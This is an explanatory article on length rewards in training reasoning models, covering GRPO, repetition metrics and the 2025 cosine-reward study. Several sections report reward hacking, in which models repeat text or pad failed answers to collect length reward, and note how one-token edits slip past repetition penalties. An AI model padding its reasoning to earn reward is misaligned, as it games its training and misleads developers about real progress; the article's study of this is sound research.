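# Length rewards in reasoning models: longer chains of thought, lost diversity and repetition

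## How reasoning models are trained, and what a length reward pays for

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. In some training runs it also depends on the length of the chain of thought, and that part of the score is called a length reward. Developers have tried length rewards because longer chains often come with better answers on hard problems, but a model can also lengthen its chain by repeating itself.

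### Why longer chains can help

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input. The model can therefore build on whatever it has already written in its chain of thought. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a longer chain means more computation before the answer.

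The extra computation may help by itself. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) cites a result by Goyal and colleagues in which added "pause" tokens improved models whose pretraining had included them. But the same paper argues that a chain's content matters, not its length, and the usual argument for long chains is also about content. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reserve the term "long chain of thought" for text that is longer than usual and in which the model tries several approaches, backtracks when one fails, and corrects its own errors. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, use the term "in-context exploration" for much the same behaviour, in which the model generates, checks and revises several hypotheses within one continuous text. A short chain has room for only one attempt,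 which is enough for an easy problem.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the standard example. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the right format, but not for length. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. In one printed example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots, breaks off with "wait", and goes back to the original equation. According to the paper's supplement, the number of such words ("wait", "mistake", "verify" and others) rose five- to sevenfold during training. On the hardest level of the MATH set of competition problems, accuracy climbed from about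 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels had reached 90% or more early on.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second large network to estimate how well the model should do.

As an example, a model answers a single question eight times, each time with its own chain of thought. Wang and colleagues used this group size, as did Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*. The answers differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A program then compares only the final answers, not the chains of thought, with the known solution. It gives each answer an outcome reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

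Next, the algorithm turns the eight rewards into advantages. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation (taken over all eight) is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers it for those in the six wrong ones, with a limit on how far one update can go. Some versions of GRPO also have their own length bias because of how they average over tokens.

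This procedure gives every token of an answer the same advantage, which matters a good deal for length rewards. If a correct answer contains one decisive step and four restatements of the question, training reinforces the restatements along with the step.

The other is the division by the standard deviation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The advantage of a correct answer rises from 1.73 when two answers in eight are correct to 2.65 when only one is. When none are correct, all eight rewards equal the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) use a tiny constant to stabilise the division.) So a model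 learns nothing from a question it fails all eight times when the outcome reward is the only reward.

### Three kinds of length reward

A length reward is any part of the training reward that depends on how long the chain of thought is. During training, it changes the model's weights, which changes the probability of every token the model later writes, including the token that ends the text. The model therefore keeps writing longer chains at test time (ordinary use and evaluation), even though length is no longer scored. Wang and colleagues trained with a cap of 8,192 tokens per answer and evaluated with a cap of 32,000.

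Two papers give reasons to reward length, even though R1-Zero's chains grew without such a reward. Wang and colleagues point out that long chains are rare, and training can only reinforce what the model has written. If a model has at least a fixed chance ε of stopping at each token, the probability that it reaches length L is at most (1 − ε)^(L−1). With a stopping chance of one in a thousand, about one attempt in 3,000 reaches 8,000 tokens. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) worried that an outcome reward might teach a model that short answers score well, because correct answers were much shorter than wrong ones in the models they examined.

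Some length rewards favour longer answers only when the answer is wrong, on the reasoning that a model that failed should have tried for longer. In the version by Wang and colleagues, length does not affect the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer loses a little reward for each token it falls short of a target length, which is a fixed amount above the length of the untrained model's answer to the same question. The cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, but it favours shorter answers when they are correct.

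Other length rewards favour longer answers of any kind, right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues simply added 0.001 for each extra token, so that a thousand more tokens earned as much as a correct answer. Chen and colleagues used

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + R_{\text{correctness}}$$

where L is the answer's length, L_max is the maximum length, and the correctness term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The fraction never exceeds 1. A wrong answer can therefore never outscore a right one, however long it is.

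Some rewards instead favour shorter answers, to save computation. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes group-based versions, including the one used to train the model Kimi k1.5, which give higher scores to the shorter answers within a group. Models exploit these rewards too, by answering too briefly, particularly on simple questions. Budget-based versions set a target length for each question and penalise departures from it, which reduces the exploitation but can make training unstable. From here on, "length reward" means one that favours longer chains, unless stated otherwise.

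### New reasoning and repeated text cost the same

A model can add a thousand tokens to its chain of thought by trying a second method or by writing out its first method again. The length reward is the same either way, because it depends only on the number of tokens. Repeating the first method is presumably easier, especially on a question that the model cannot solve.

Under the advantage formula, training can strongly reinforce the padding. In the earlier example where all eight answers are wrong, suppose the reward is that of Chen and colleagues, with a maximum length of 8,000 tokens. Seven answers stop at 2,000 tokens and score 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The eighth repeats the same failed argument until it reaches 6,000 tokens, and scores −0.25. The mean is −0.6875 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the padded answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer received under the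 outcome reward. Making the length term ten times smaller would not change this, because in a group with no correct answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. So on the hardest questions, where the outcome reward gives no signal, length can be the only signal.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It is much older than reasoning models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as its most common form. In most of those cases, a reward model trained to imitate human ratings happens to prefer long answers, whereas developers who use a length reward build in that preference deliberately.

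Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, on questions about where objects are in a picture. With a reward of 0.001 per token, its answers grew much longer while its accuracy stayed about the same. Asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model answered that the giraffe was in the foreground, that the person was not directly above it, that the person was not directly below it, and so on, repeating such sentences until it hit the token limit. This is one answer from one two-billion-parameter model, and Zhou and colleagues did not count how many others were like it.

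Chen and colleagues saw accuracy fall and attributed it to truncation. Every training run has a maximum length, and an answer that reaches it is cut off, usually before stating a result. As the length reward made answers longer, a smaller share of them finished, and more questions went unanswered. Truncation can also happen without a length reward. Yeo and colleagues saw chains of thought outgrow a 16,000-token window under a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. Even a chain that never repeats itself can run out of room. Trainers can score a truncated answer as wrong, or leave it out of the update because nobody knows how it would have ended. Chen and colleagues tried leaving truncated answers out, among other options, but doing so also removes a penalty that discourages long answers.

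From these runs Chen and colleagues concluded that length is a consequence of better reasoning, not a cause. A good deal of evidence supports them. For one seven-billion-parameter model they tested on MATH problems, correct answers averaged about 3,300 tokens and wrong ones about 14,400. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as puzzles got harder, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, while the average output of the models compared rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. Its measure of how efficiently a chain's reasoning flows had almost no correlation with token count (r = −0.05). *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy rises with chain length up to a point and then declines. None of this contradicts R1-Zero, because a model that has learned to check its work will write more than it used to on the same question,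 and any model will write more on questions it can't solve.

But length rewards can raise accuracy, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that they never work. A year later, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy with a length reward for wrong answers. Their model's text also became more repetitive, as measured by the distinct-context ratio, the number of different ten-token sequences in a chain divided by the chain's length. Useful exploration and padding both grew in the same run, and neither the accuracy nor the token count would have revealed the padding.

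### Repetition and mode collapse

Repetition of this kind is a loss of diversity within one chain of thought, while mode collapse is a loss of diversity across separate answers to the same question. People sometimes use "diversity" for both, but either problem can occur without the other. Eight answers may be near-copies of one another even if none of them repeats itself, or each may repeat a different sentence over and over.

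Wang and colleagues measured repetition and mode collapse separately. They measured repetition by counting distinct token sequences within a chain. For mode collapse, they used a count across the whole training run together with the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain what to write.

The two losses also affect training differently. If all eight answers in a group are near-copies, they tend to be all correct or all wrong. When they are, an outcome reward gives each of them zero advantage, and the model learns nothing from that question. Eight heavily padded answers can still differ in their results, and training then reinforces the padding in the correct ones.

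## How repetition in a chain of thought is counted

Most measures of repetition compare the amount of distinct text in a chain of thought with the total amount. They differ mainly in the unit of text they count.

### Tokens, n-grams and contexts

The simplest unit for counting repetition is the token. The distinct-token ratio is the number of different tokens divided by the total number of tokens. If each letter is one token, a chain consisting of "a b c d" written three times has 4 different tokens out of 12, a ratio of 0.33.

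An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The runs overlap, so a text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 of them. The distinct n-gram ratio is the number of different n-grams divided by that total. The toy chain has ten trigrams (runs of three), but only four are different ("a b c", "b c d", "c d a" and "d a b"), so the ratio is 4/10, or 0.40. Some researchers instead report the repeated share, which is one minus the distinct n-gram ratio, or 0.60 here. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*.

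Counting repeats with longer n-grams is stricter, because more of the same tokens must recur in the same order. For example, "a b c d" and "d c b a" share all their tokens but no trigram. This matters in mathematics, where the same few symbols appear in every line whether or not the argument is making progress.

The distinct-context ratio of Wang and colleagues uses runs of ten. Its numerator, the number of different 10-grams in one chain, is the distinct-context count:

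$$C_{\text{context}} = \left|\{(y_{t-9},\dots,y_t) : t = 1,\dots,L\}\right|, \qquad R_{\text{context}} = \frac{C_{\text{context}}}{L}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t. The count cannot exceed L, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that almost no ten-token run occurs more than once.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a standard way to encourage exploration is to count how often a program has visited each state and give it a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. For a language model, the state is everything it has written so far, which grows with each token, so a chain never returns to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only the last ten tokens and treat two points in a chain as the same state if those ten match. They cite a 2014 paper on word embeddings as evidence that meaning lies mostly in local patterns, but that is thin support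 for treating ten tokens as a step of reasoning. It seems safer to read the count as a measure of how much the wording varies.

### When the count and the ratio disagree

In a hypothetical example, a model's chains have 2,000 tokens and 1,900 distinct contexts before training, and 6,000 tokens and 4,800 distinct contexts after training with a length reward. The ratio of distinct contexts to tokens drops from 0.95 to 0.80, even though the number of distinct contexts more than doubles. The additional 4,000 tokens bring 2,900 new contexts, so 72.5% of the added text is new.

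Now suppose that the additional 4,000 tokens are one 50-token phrase, written 80 times. However many times the phrase repeats, it adds only 50 different ten-token runs, plus a few where it begins. The count of different runs rises to about 1,950, and the ratio falls to about 0.33.

In both cases the count rose and the ratio fell. Adding text to a chain can never lower its count, so a rising count is weak evidence of better reasoning, and the ratio can fall even when much of the added text is new. The cases differ in how much the count grew per added token, 0.725 in the first and about 0.01 in the second, so it helps to have the length, count and ratio together. In pilot runs by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between length and count was above 0.96, so the count alone would have added little information beyond the length.

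Averages can also be misleading. Five chains with a ratio of 0.95 and one looping chain with a ratio of 0.05 have a mean of 0.80. Six mildly repetitive chains could have the same mean, but the two cases probably need different remedies.

### The choice of n

Suppose a 15-token sentence appears a second time with different text around it. It produces ten repeated n-grams with n = 6, six with n = 10, and only one with n = 15. A small n therefore counts short repeats, including harmless ones, while a large n misses most of them.

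Wang and colleagues compared n = 6, 10 and 15, and settled on 10. With n = 6, the measure often counted LaTeX formatting, the code that typesets formulas, as redundancy. With n = 15, the count stayed high even for chains that kept making the same point in other words. They chose 10 by reading examples, and give no figures for how often each setting was wrong. But the comparison between their length-rewarded model and the baseline came out the same way at all three values, so the choice of n matters little for comparing two runs. The ratio itself depends heavily on n, so a ratio at n = 10 is not comparable with one at n = 4.

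At n = 10, small edits can hide repetition from the count. If a model repeats a 50-token passage but changes one number each time, ten of the 50 ten-token runs are new on every pass. If the repeated sentence is ten tokens long and one word changes each time, every ten-token run includes a changed word, and the whole text can count as new. The answer about the giraffe in the previous section comes close to this pattern. With n = 6, four in ten runs in a text with this pattern would still count as repeats.

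### Why longer texts get lower ratios

Ratios of this kind entered language-model research through chatbots. Early neural chat systems tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know". In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) measured how varied a system's replies were by counting the different single words and the different two-word sequences, then dividing each count by the total number of words. These scores, called distinct-1 and distinct-2, became standard after the paper was formally published in 2016. On Twitter conversations, distinct-2 was 0.107 for the ordinary system and 0.270 for their best alternative. The distinct-context ratio is calculated in nearly the same way, but within a single chain of thought rather than across replies to different messages.

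Li and colleagues divided the number of different tokens by the total number of tokens "to avoid favoring long sentences", but this overcorrects and favors short ones. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) drew texts of different lengths from one fixed, artificial distribution of words, so that only length varied, and the ratio still fell sharply as the texts got longer. Each new token adds one to the total, but it adds one to the number of different tokens only if it has not appeared before, and in a long text most of the likely tokens already have. Liu and colleagues note that psychologists had met the same problem in children's speech, and cite work from 1944.

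The effect is easy to calculate for a text whose tokens come at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, all equally likely. The expected number of different tokens in a text of C tokens is

$$V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

With V = 30,522, the vocabulary size in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the expected ratio is 0.97 at 2,000 tokens, 0.91 at 6,000 and 0.64 at 30,000. The ratio falls faster in real text because real text relies on common words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds up the distinct n-gram ratios for n = 1 to 4, which gives a maximum score of 4. Full news articles scored 2.64 and their first three sentences scored 3.04, a difference that is better explained by length than by the writing becoming repetitive after the third sentence.

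Researchers correct for text length in several ways. The crudest is to compare texts of equal length. *SPA* (2026), a study of rewritten articles used as training data, cuts every text to 100 words before measuring it. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* notes that cutting hides any repetition near the end of a long text. This is a serious problem for chains of thought, because a model that gets stuck in a loop repeats itself at the end.

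A second correction uses the whole text. It computes the distinct-token ratio inside a fixed-size window, moves the window along and averages the results. On the news articles, this almost removes the difference, with 0.837 for the full articles and 0.856 for their opening sentences. However, it misses repetition across distances longer than the window. If a model works through a method at the start of its chain and copies it out again 5,000 tokens later, no window of a few hundred tokens contains both versions.

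Liu and colleagues instead divide the number of different tokens by the expected number from the formula above to get an expectation-adjusted score. In one comparison, two chat systems tied on the old ratio, although one wrote longer replies (9.9 words on average, against 8.7). The system with longer replies ranked higher on the adjusted score and with human raters. Over ten systems, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one set of dialogues, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the adjusted score as independent of length. This overstates the result, because Liu and colleagues found that the score still declined for longer texts on Twitter data, and the formula assumes that all words are equally common.

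One can also skip the theory and compare each text with real texts of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) sorted 800,000 model-written stories by word count and divided the scores at each length into tenths, so that a new story could be ranked against others of the same length. The same could work for chains of thought, but someone would first have to collect many healthy chains at every length, on problems of similar difficulty.

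Length affects the distinct-context ratio less than the distinct-token ratio. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different 10-grams, so a random text would practically never repeat one, and its ratio would stay near 1 at any length. For the same reason, the expectation adjustment would change nothing at n = 10. Mathematical writing, however, restates definitions and copies equations from line to line, and a longer chain has more earlier text for each new line to match, so some decline is normal. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 is hard to interpret without a healthy chain of 6,000 tokens for comparison, but a fall to 0.33 can be interpreted without one.

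### Threshold rules

A threshold rule flags a chain of thought once any n-gram occurs too often, regardless of the overall share of repeated text. For the repetition part of their training reward, Wang and colleagues set the limit at ten occurrences of the same ten-token run. They also tried a limit of six, but suspect that it penalised ordinary mathematical habits such as restating variables. Researchers who want to detect only full repetition loops use higher limits. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) requires a 30-token run to appear at least 20 times. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) searched for any stretch of text repeated at least 20 times and used GPT-4o as a second check.

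These rules detect loops well, because hardly any useful text contains the same 30 tokens 20 times. They are poor at detecting milder repetition. If a model writes a 3,000-token argument and then repeats it word for word, half of its chain is a copy, but each run of tokens may occur only twice. The distinct-context ratio would be about 0.5, and none of the rules above would flag the chain.

### Compression

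File compressors such as gzip and zlib shrink a text by replacing repeated passages with short references to their earlier occurrences. The size of the compressed file therefore measures repetition without anyone having to choose an n-gram length.

Ginart and colleagues give the number of bits one compressor of this family uses. A passage of L tokens that also occurred D tokens earlier takes log L + log D + 1 bits, and a token with no earlier match takes log V + 1 bits, where V is the vocabulary size and the logarithms are to base 2. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token with no earlier match takes about 18 bits, so a new 50-token phrase takes about 900. If the same phrase follows immediately, the second copy takes about 12 bits.

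*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this to reasoning models. It divides the compressed size of a chain by its original size, caps the result at 1, and multiplies it by the number of tokens to get a kind of effective length. A 6,000-token chain that shrinks to 30% of its size would count as 1,800 tokens. The ratio and the effective length correspond to the distinct-context ratio and count. Ordinary prose also compresses. The news articles in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shrank to about 38% of their size, so a healthy ratio is far below 1. That paper divides original size by compressed size instead, so a higher value there means more repetition, while in *Beyond Accuracy* it means less.

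Compressors only look back a certain distance, about 32,000 characters for gzip and 512 tokens in the experiments of Ginart and colleagues, so they miss copies of anything earlier. Like n-gram counts, they match only exact text. *Beyond Accuracy* warns that its measure does not check whether a step is correct or relevant. Random characters are almost impossible to compress and hardly ever form the same n-gram twice, so both kinds of measure find very little repetition in gibberish.

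Nie and colleagues detect reworded repetition by converting each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning and checking whether its similarity to any earlier sentence is above 0.9. This method probably overcounts repetition in mathematics, where two sentences that test x = 3 and x = 4 can be nearly identical but both necessary.

### Keyword counts

Some researchers count words that often introduce a second look, such as "wait" or "alternatively". In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a cyclic reasoning ratio, the share of a chain's sentences that contain at least one word from such a list. They trained three Qwen3 models with a reward for correct answers plus a term that favoured longer chains. In one example, a model works out that the perimeter of a room is 60 feet, writes "Wait", and repeats the calculation. In another, a model uses 5,193 tokens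 on 6 + 6/2.

The cyclic reasoning ratio rose on average between training steps 1–15 and steps 31–45, and it tended to rise more on questions where the chains had grown more. He and colleagues acknowledge that the keywords used to compute it can also introduce a useful check, so they look only at the change in the ratio. A bigger problem is that they chose the keywords by reading outputs from the later, unstable steps. The keywords were therefore likely to match those outputs better than earlier ones, which may explain part of the rise. Their printed examples do show repetition, but counting n-grams in the same chains would have given stronger evidence.

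Papers also use the same words as evidence for opposite conclusions. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) counts them as self-reflection, using a list of 17 expressions. "Wait" made up about 97% of the cases found in outputs from DeepSeek-R1. *ExpThink* (2026) counts them as overthinking and presents an 86% drop in "wait" as an improvement, which is partly justified because accuracy also rose slightly. The count therefore cannot show whether a rise in "wait" reflects better checking or more padding.

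Raw keyword counts depend on length as well. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer, they also contained more reflective words. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not adjust for length, and recalculates the measure as a rate per 1,000 tokens. Keyword counts also miss reflection that uses none of the listed words, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out. To catch it, that paper used GPT-4o-mini to read the answers, but the model also made mistakes, particularly on long and complex answers.

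In the table below, L is the chain's length in tokens.

| Measure | Formula | What it catches | What fools it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-token ratio | different tokens / L | narrow vocabulary, tight loops | length: healthy long texts score low |
| Distinct n-gram ratio | different n-grams / (L − n + 1) | copied runs of n tokens or more | formatting if n is small, light edits if n is large |
| Distinct-context count | number of different 10-grams in the chain | the amount of different wording | length: it never falls when text is added |
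| Distinct-context ratio | distinct-context count / L | the share of copied text | rewording, one changed word in every ten, gibberish |
| Moving-window ratio | mean distinct-token ratio over windows of fixed size | repetition at close range, in chains of any length | copies further apart than the window |
| Expectation-adjusted score | different tokens / number expected in random text of equal length | narrow vocabulary, with less effect of length | the uneven word frequencies of real text |
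| Threshold rule | flag if any n-gram occurs more than k times | repetition loops | a long argument written out twice |
| Compression ratio | compressed size / original size | copied text, without a choice of n | distant copies, rewording, gibberish |
| Sentence similarity | flag if similarity to an earlier sentence exceeds 0.9 | reworded repetition | parallel steps with different numbers |
| Keyword share | sentences with a listed word / all sentences | announced rechecking | useful checks, and repetition without the listed words |

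## The cosine length reward of 2025, and the first clear case of repetition for reward

In February 2025, Yeo and colleagues reported that a model trained with a length reward had started repeating itself on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. This seems to be the first clear case of a reasoning model repeating itself to earn reward. They had introduced the length reward to control length, because models trained without it produced chains of thought that outgrew the context window.

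### Runaway chains under a plain reward

Yeo and colleagues started from two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. To get long chains of thought, they first fine-tuned both on solutions written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The problems came from the MATH training set, and they kept only solutions with a correct final answer. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same 7,500 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for length. The context window held 16,384 tokens, with 2,048 for the question and 14,336 for the answer.

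Both models wrote longer and longer chains until they ran into the limit. More and more answers then ended without a result, and accuracy fell, at some points to nearly zero. Length fluctuated more in the weaker model, Llama. Yeo and colleagues note that two other teams had already seen unstable length and responded by penalizing length and repetition.

The share of answers that overran the window levelled off below 100%. A truncated answer gets no reward, which is worse than average whenever some other answers are correct, so training discourages truncation even without an explicit penalty. This effect was evidently too weak. Yeo and colleagues left the plain-reward run of the Qwen model out of a later comparison because it had collapsed.

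### The cosine reward

The new reward favours short answers when they are correct and long ones when they are wrong. It also had to score every correct answer higher than any wrong one.

Yeo and colleagues chose a value for the shortest possible answer and another for the longest, and joined the two with half a cosine wave, which is smooth and easy to tune:

$$r(L) = r_{\text{long}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{long}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

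Here L is the length of the answer and L_max is the maximum of 14,336 tokens. For correct answers the reward falls from +2 to +1 as the length grows, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. An answer that hits the maximum gets −10. The formula gives these values:

| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 (a quarter of the maximum) | 1.85 | −8.54 |
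| 7,168 (half) | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 (three quarters) | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 (cut off) | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The reward gives the model a strong incentive to lengthen wrong answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer after 2,000 tokens, for a reward of −9.5. If it pads the same answer to 12,000 tokens, the reward rises to −0.6, a gain of 8.9. Solving the problem in 2,000 tokens would raise the reward to 1.95, a gain of 11.5. Padding therefore provides more than three quarters of the gain from solving the problem, and the model can do it on every question.

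On the Llama model, the cosine reward nevertheless kept both length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward had, and benchmark scores improved. Although the cosine reward favours longer wrong answers, other parts of it discourage length. The plain reward gives 0 to both truncated answers and finished wrong ones, so a model that is going to fail loses nothing by running to the limit. Under the cosine reward, it loses up to ten points by doing so. Correct answers also lose up to a point for length. Since all of this changed at once, the runs can't show which part was responsible for the improvement, and a penalty for hitting the limit might have been enough by itself.

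The team later published a revised version of the paper at a conference as *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The first name in the citation changed because Edward Yeo is Shiming Yang's English name. The new version adds results for a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, trained without the fine-tuning stage. After 80 training steps, the model's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 46.9% with the cosine reward and 45.1% with the plain one.

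### An error in the printed formula

The formula above is not quite the one in the paper. Yeo and colleagues borrowed theirs from a schedule for learning rates and printed it as

$$\mathrm{CosFn}(t, T, \eta_{\min}, \eta_{\max}) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{t\pi}{T}\right)$$

At t = 0 the cosine is 1 and the function equals η_max, its last argument. At t = T it equals η_min. But the definition of the reward passes the value for length zero as η_min and the value for the maximum length as η_max. Taken literally, this reverses the reward. As answers got longer, the reward for wrong ones would fall from 0 to −10 and the reward for correct ones would rise. The definition is the same in the conference version.

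The paper's text clearly states the intended direction, and two public libraries that reimplement the reward follow it. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the company's training library, TRL, swaps the two end values for wrong answers so that short ones are penalized more. The other library, Swift, avoids the problem by naming each end value after the length it belongs to, as its documentation page *Reward Function* shows. The mistake is therefore almost certainly in the notation, and one of the tuning runs described at the end of this section supports that.

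### Repetition on hard questions

To study the hack, Yeo and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Llama model twice with the cosine reward, once with a repetition penalty and once without. Each run went through the 7,500 problems eight times and sampled 16 answers per problem each time, for a total of 960,000 answers.

Without the penalty, and after enough training, the model lengthened its chains on hard questions by repeating itself. At the same time, it used the word "alternatively" less and less often on MATH problems. Yeo and colleagues counted this word to estimate how often the model branches, or drops one approach and tries another. They attribute both changes to reward hacking. The reward was meant to encourage the model to try more approaches to hard problems, but it seems to have tried fewer.

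The evidence for this is partly indirect, because the paper describes the repetition but doesn't measure how it grew during the run, for example with an n-gram count. The falling count of "alternatively" is more convincing than most keyword counts, because length can't explain the drop if chains grew overall.

How often a model writes "alternatively" is still a poor measure of how well it reasons. In a separate experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first fine-tuning it on long chains of thought. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems, rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but its use of "alternatively", "wait" and "recheck" did not increase significantly. So a model can become much more accurate without branching more, at least as measured by these words.

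The hack was worse when training accuracy was low. Yeo and colleagues explain that the cosine reward then pushes harder towards length, and the settings make it possible to calculate by how much. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, whatever the length of its answer. Going from the shortest answer to one just under the limit costs a correct answer 1 point and gains a wrong answer 10. The expected gain is

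$$10(1-p) - p = 10 - 11p$$

With p = 0.2, the model gains 7.8 points on average by writing as much as it can, and with p = 0.8 it gains 1.2. The gain reaches zero at p = 10/11, so the reward favours short answers only on questions that the model gets right more than about 91% of the time. On other questions it favours long answers, even if the extra length doesn't improve accuracy.

The end values therefore matter more than the shape of the curve. In Hugging Face's version, the default values run from 1 to 0.5 for correct answers and from −1 to −0.5 for wrong ones. The same calculation gives a balance point of 50%, so the reward mostly pushes a model that is usually right towards shorter answers. This may be why the documentation describes the reward as favouring concise reasoning.

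The incentive to repeat is strongest on questions that the model never solves, where length can be the only signal. These are the hard questions on which the reward was meant to encourage exploration.

### Penalising the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues countered the hack with a penalty for repeated n-grams. They set n to 40 and the penalty to −0.05 per token. The algorithm goes through a finished answer from left to right:

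1. It starts with an empty list of sequences and gives every token a penalty of 0.
2. It takes the 40 tokens that begin at the current position and checks whether the same sequence is already on the list.
3. If so, it sets the penalty of all 40 tokens to −0.05.
4. It adds the sequence to the list, moves one token to the right and goes back to step 2, until fewer than 40 tokens remain.

The first copy of a passage gets no penalty, because its sequences are not on the list yet. If a 100-token passage appears a second time, it contains 61 repeated sequences, which together cover all 100 tokens. Each token gets −0.05 only once, however many repeated sequences it belongs to, so the second copy gets a total penalty of 5 points.

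If the model writes a ten-token phrase over and over, the penalty applies from token 11 onwards, because the sequence that starts there is identical to the one that starts at token 1. A repeated sentence of 39 tokens is not penalized as long as the text around it differs, so the model can restate definitions and equations, which mathematical writing needs. But the model can also avoid the penalty altogether by changing one token in every 40.

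One more token raises the reward of a wrong answer by at most 0.0011, at half the maximum length, where the cosine curve is steepest. The penalty for a repeated token is about 45 times as large.

With the penalty, the Llama model wrote shorter chains and scored higher on the benchmarks. This is the best evidence that much of the extra length had been useless, since the model was more accurate without the repetition. The improvement in scores did not appear in the 32-billion-parameter model of Yang and colleagues, whose average after 80 steps was 46.8% with the penalty and 46.9% without it. With the penalty, that model scored 1.1 percentage points higher on TheoremQA, a set of 800 university-level questions, and 1.6 points lower on a sample of general exam questions.

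One possible reason is that the larger model had less to gain from padding. It solved about 82% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with less than 60% for the Llama model, and by the calculation above, higher accuracy means a weaker incentive to write longer chains. Another is that 80 steps may not have been enough for the hack to develop. The paper does not report how repetitive the larger model's chains were, so it's hard to tell whether the penalty failed to help or there was no repetition to correct.

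Other developers soon adapted the cosine reward, including Microsoft for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Hugging Face recommends using the reward and the penalty together in its *Paper Index*, although its version of the penalty scores the whole answer instead of individual tokens.

### Separate discount factors

The penalty worked best when Yeo and colleagues applied it to the repeated tokens rather than as one deduction at the end of the answer. They argue that the model can learn more easily what to avoid if the feedback shows where the repetition was. They could target individual tokens because they trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. As described earlier, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, but PPO can give each token its own, using a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that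 followed minus this prediction.

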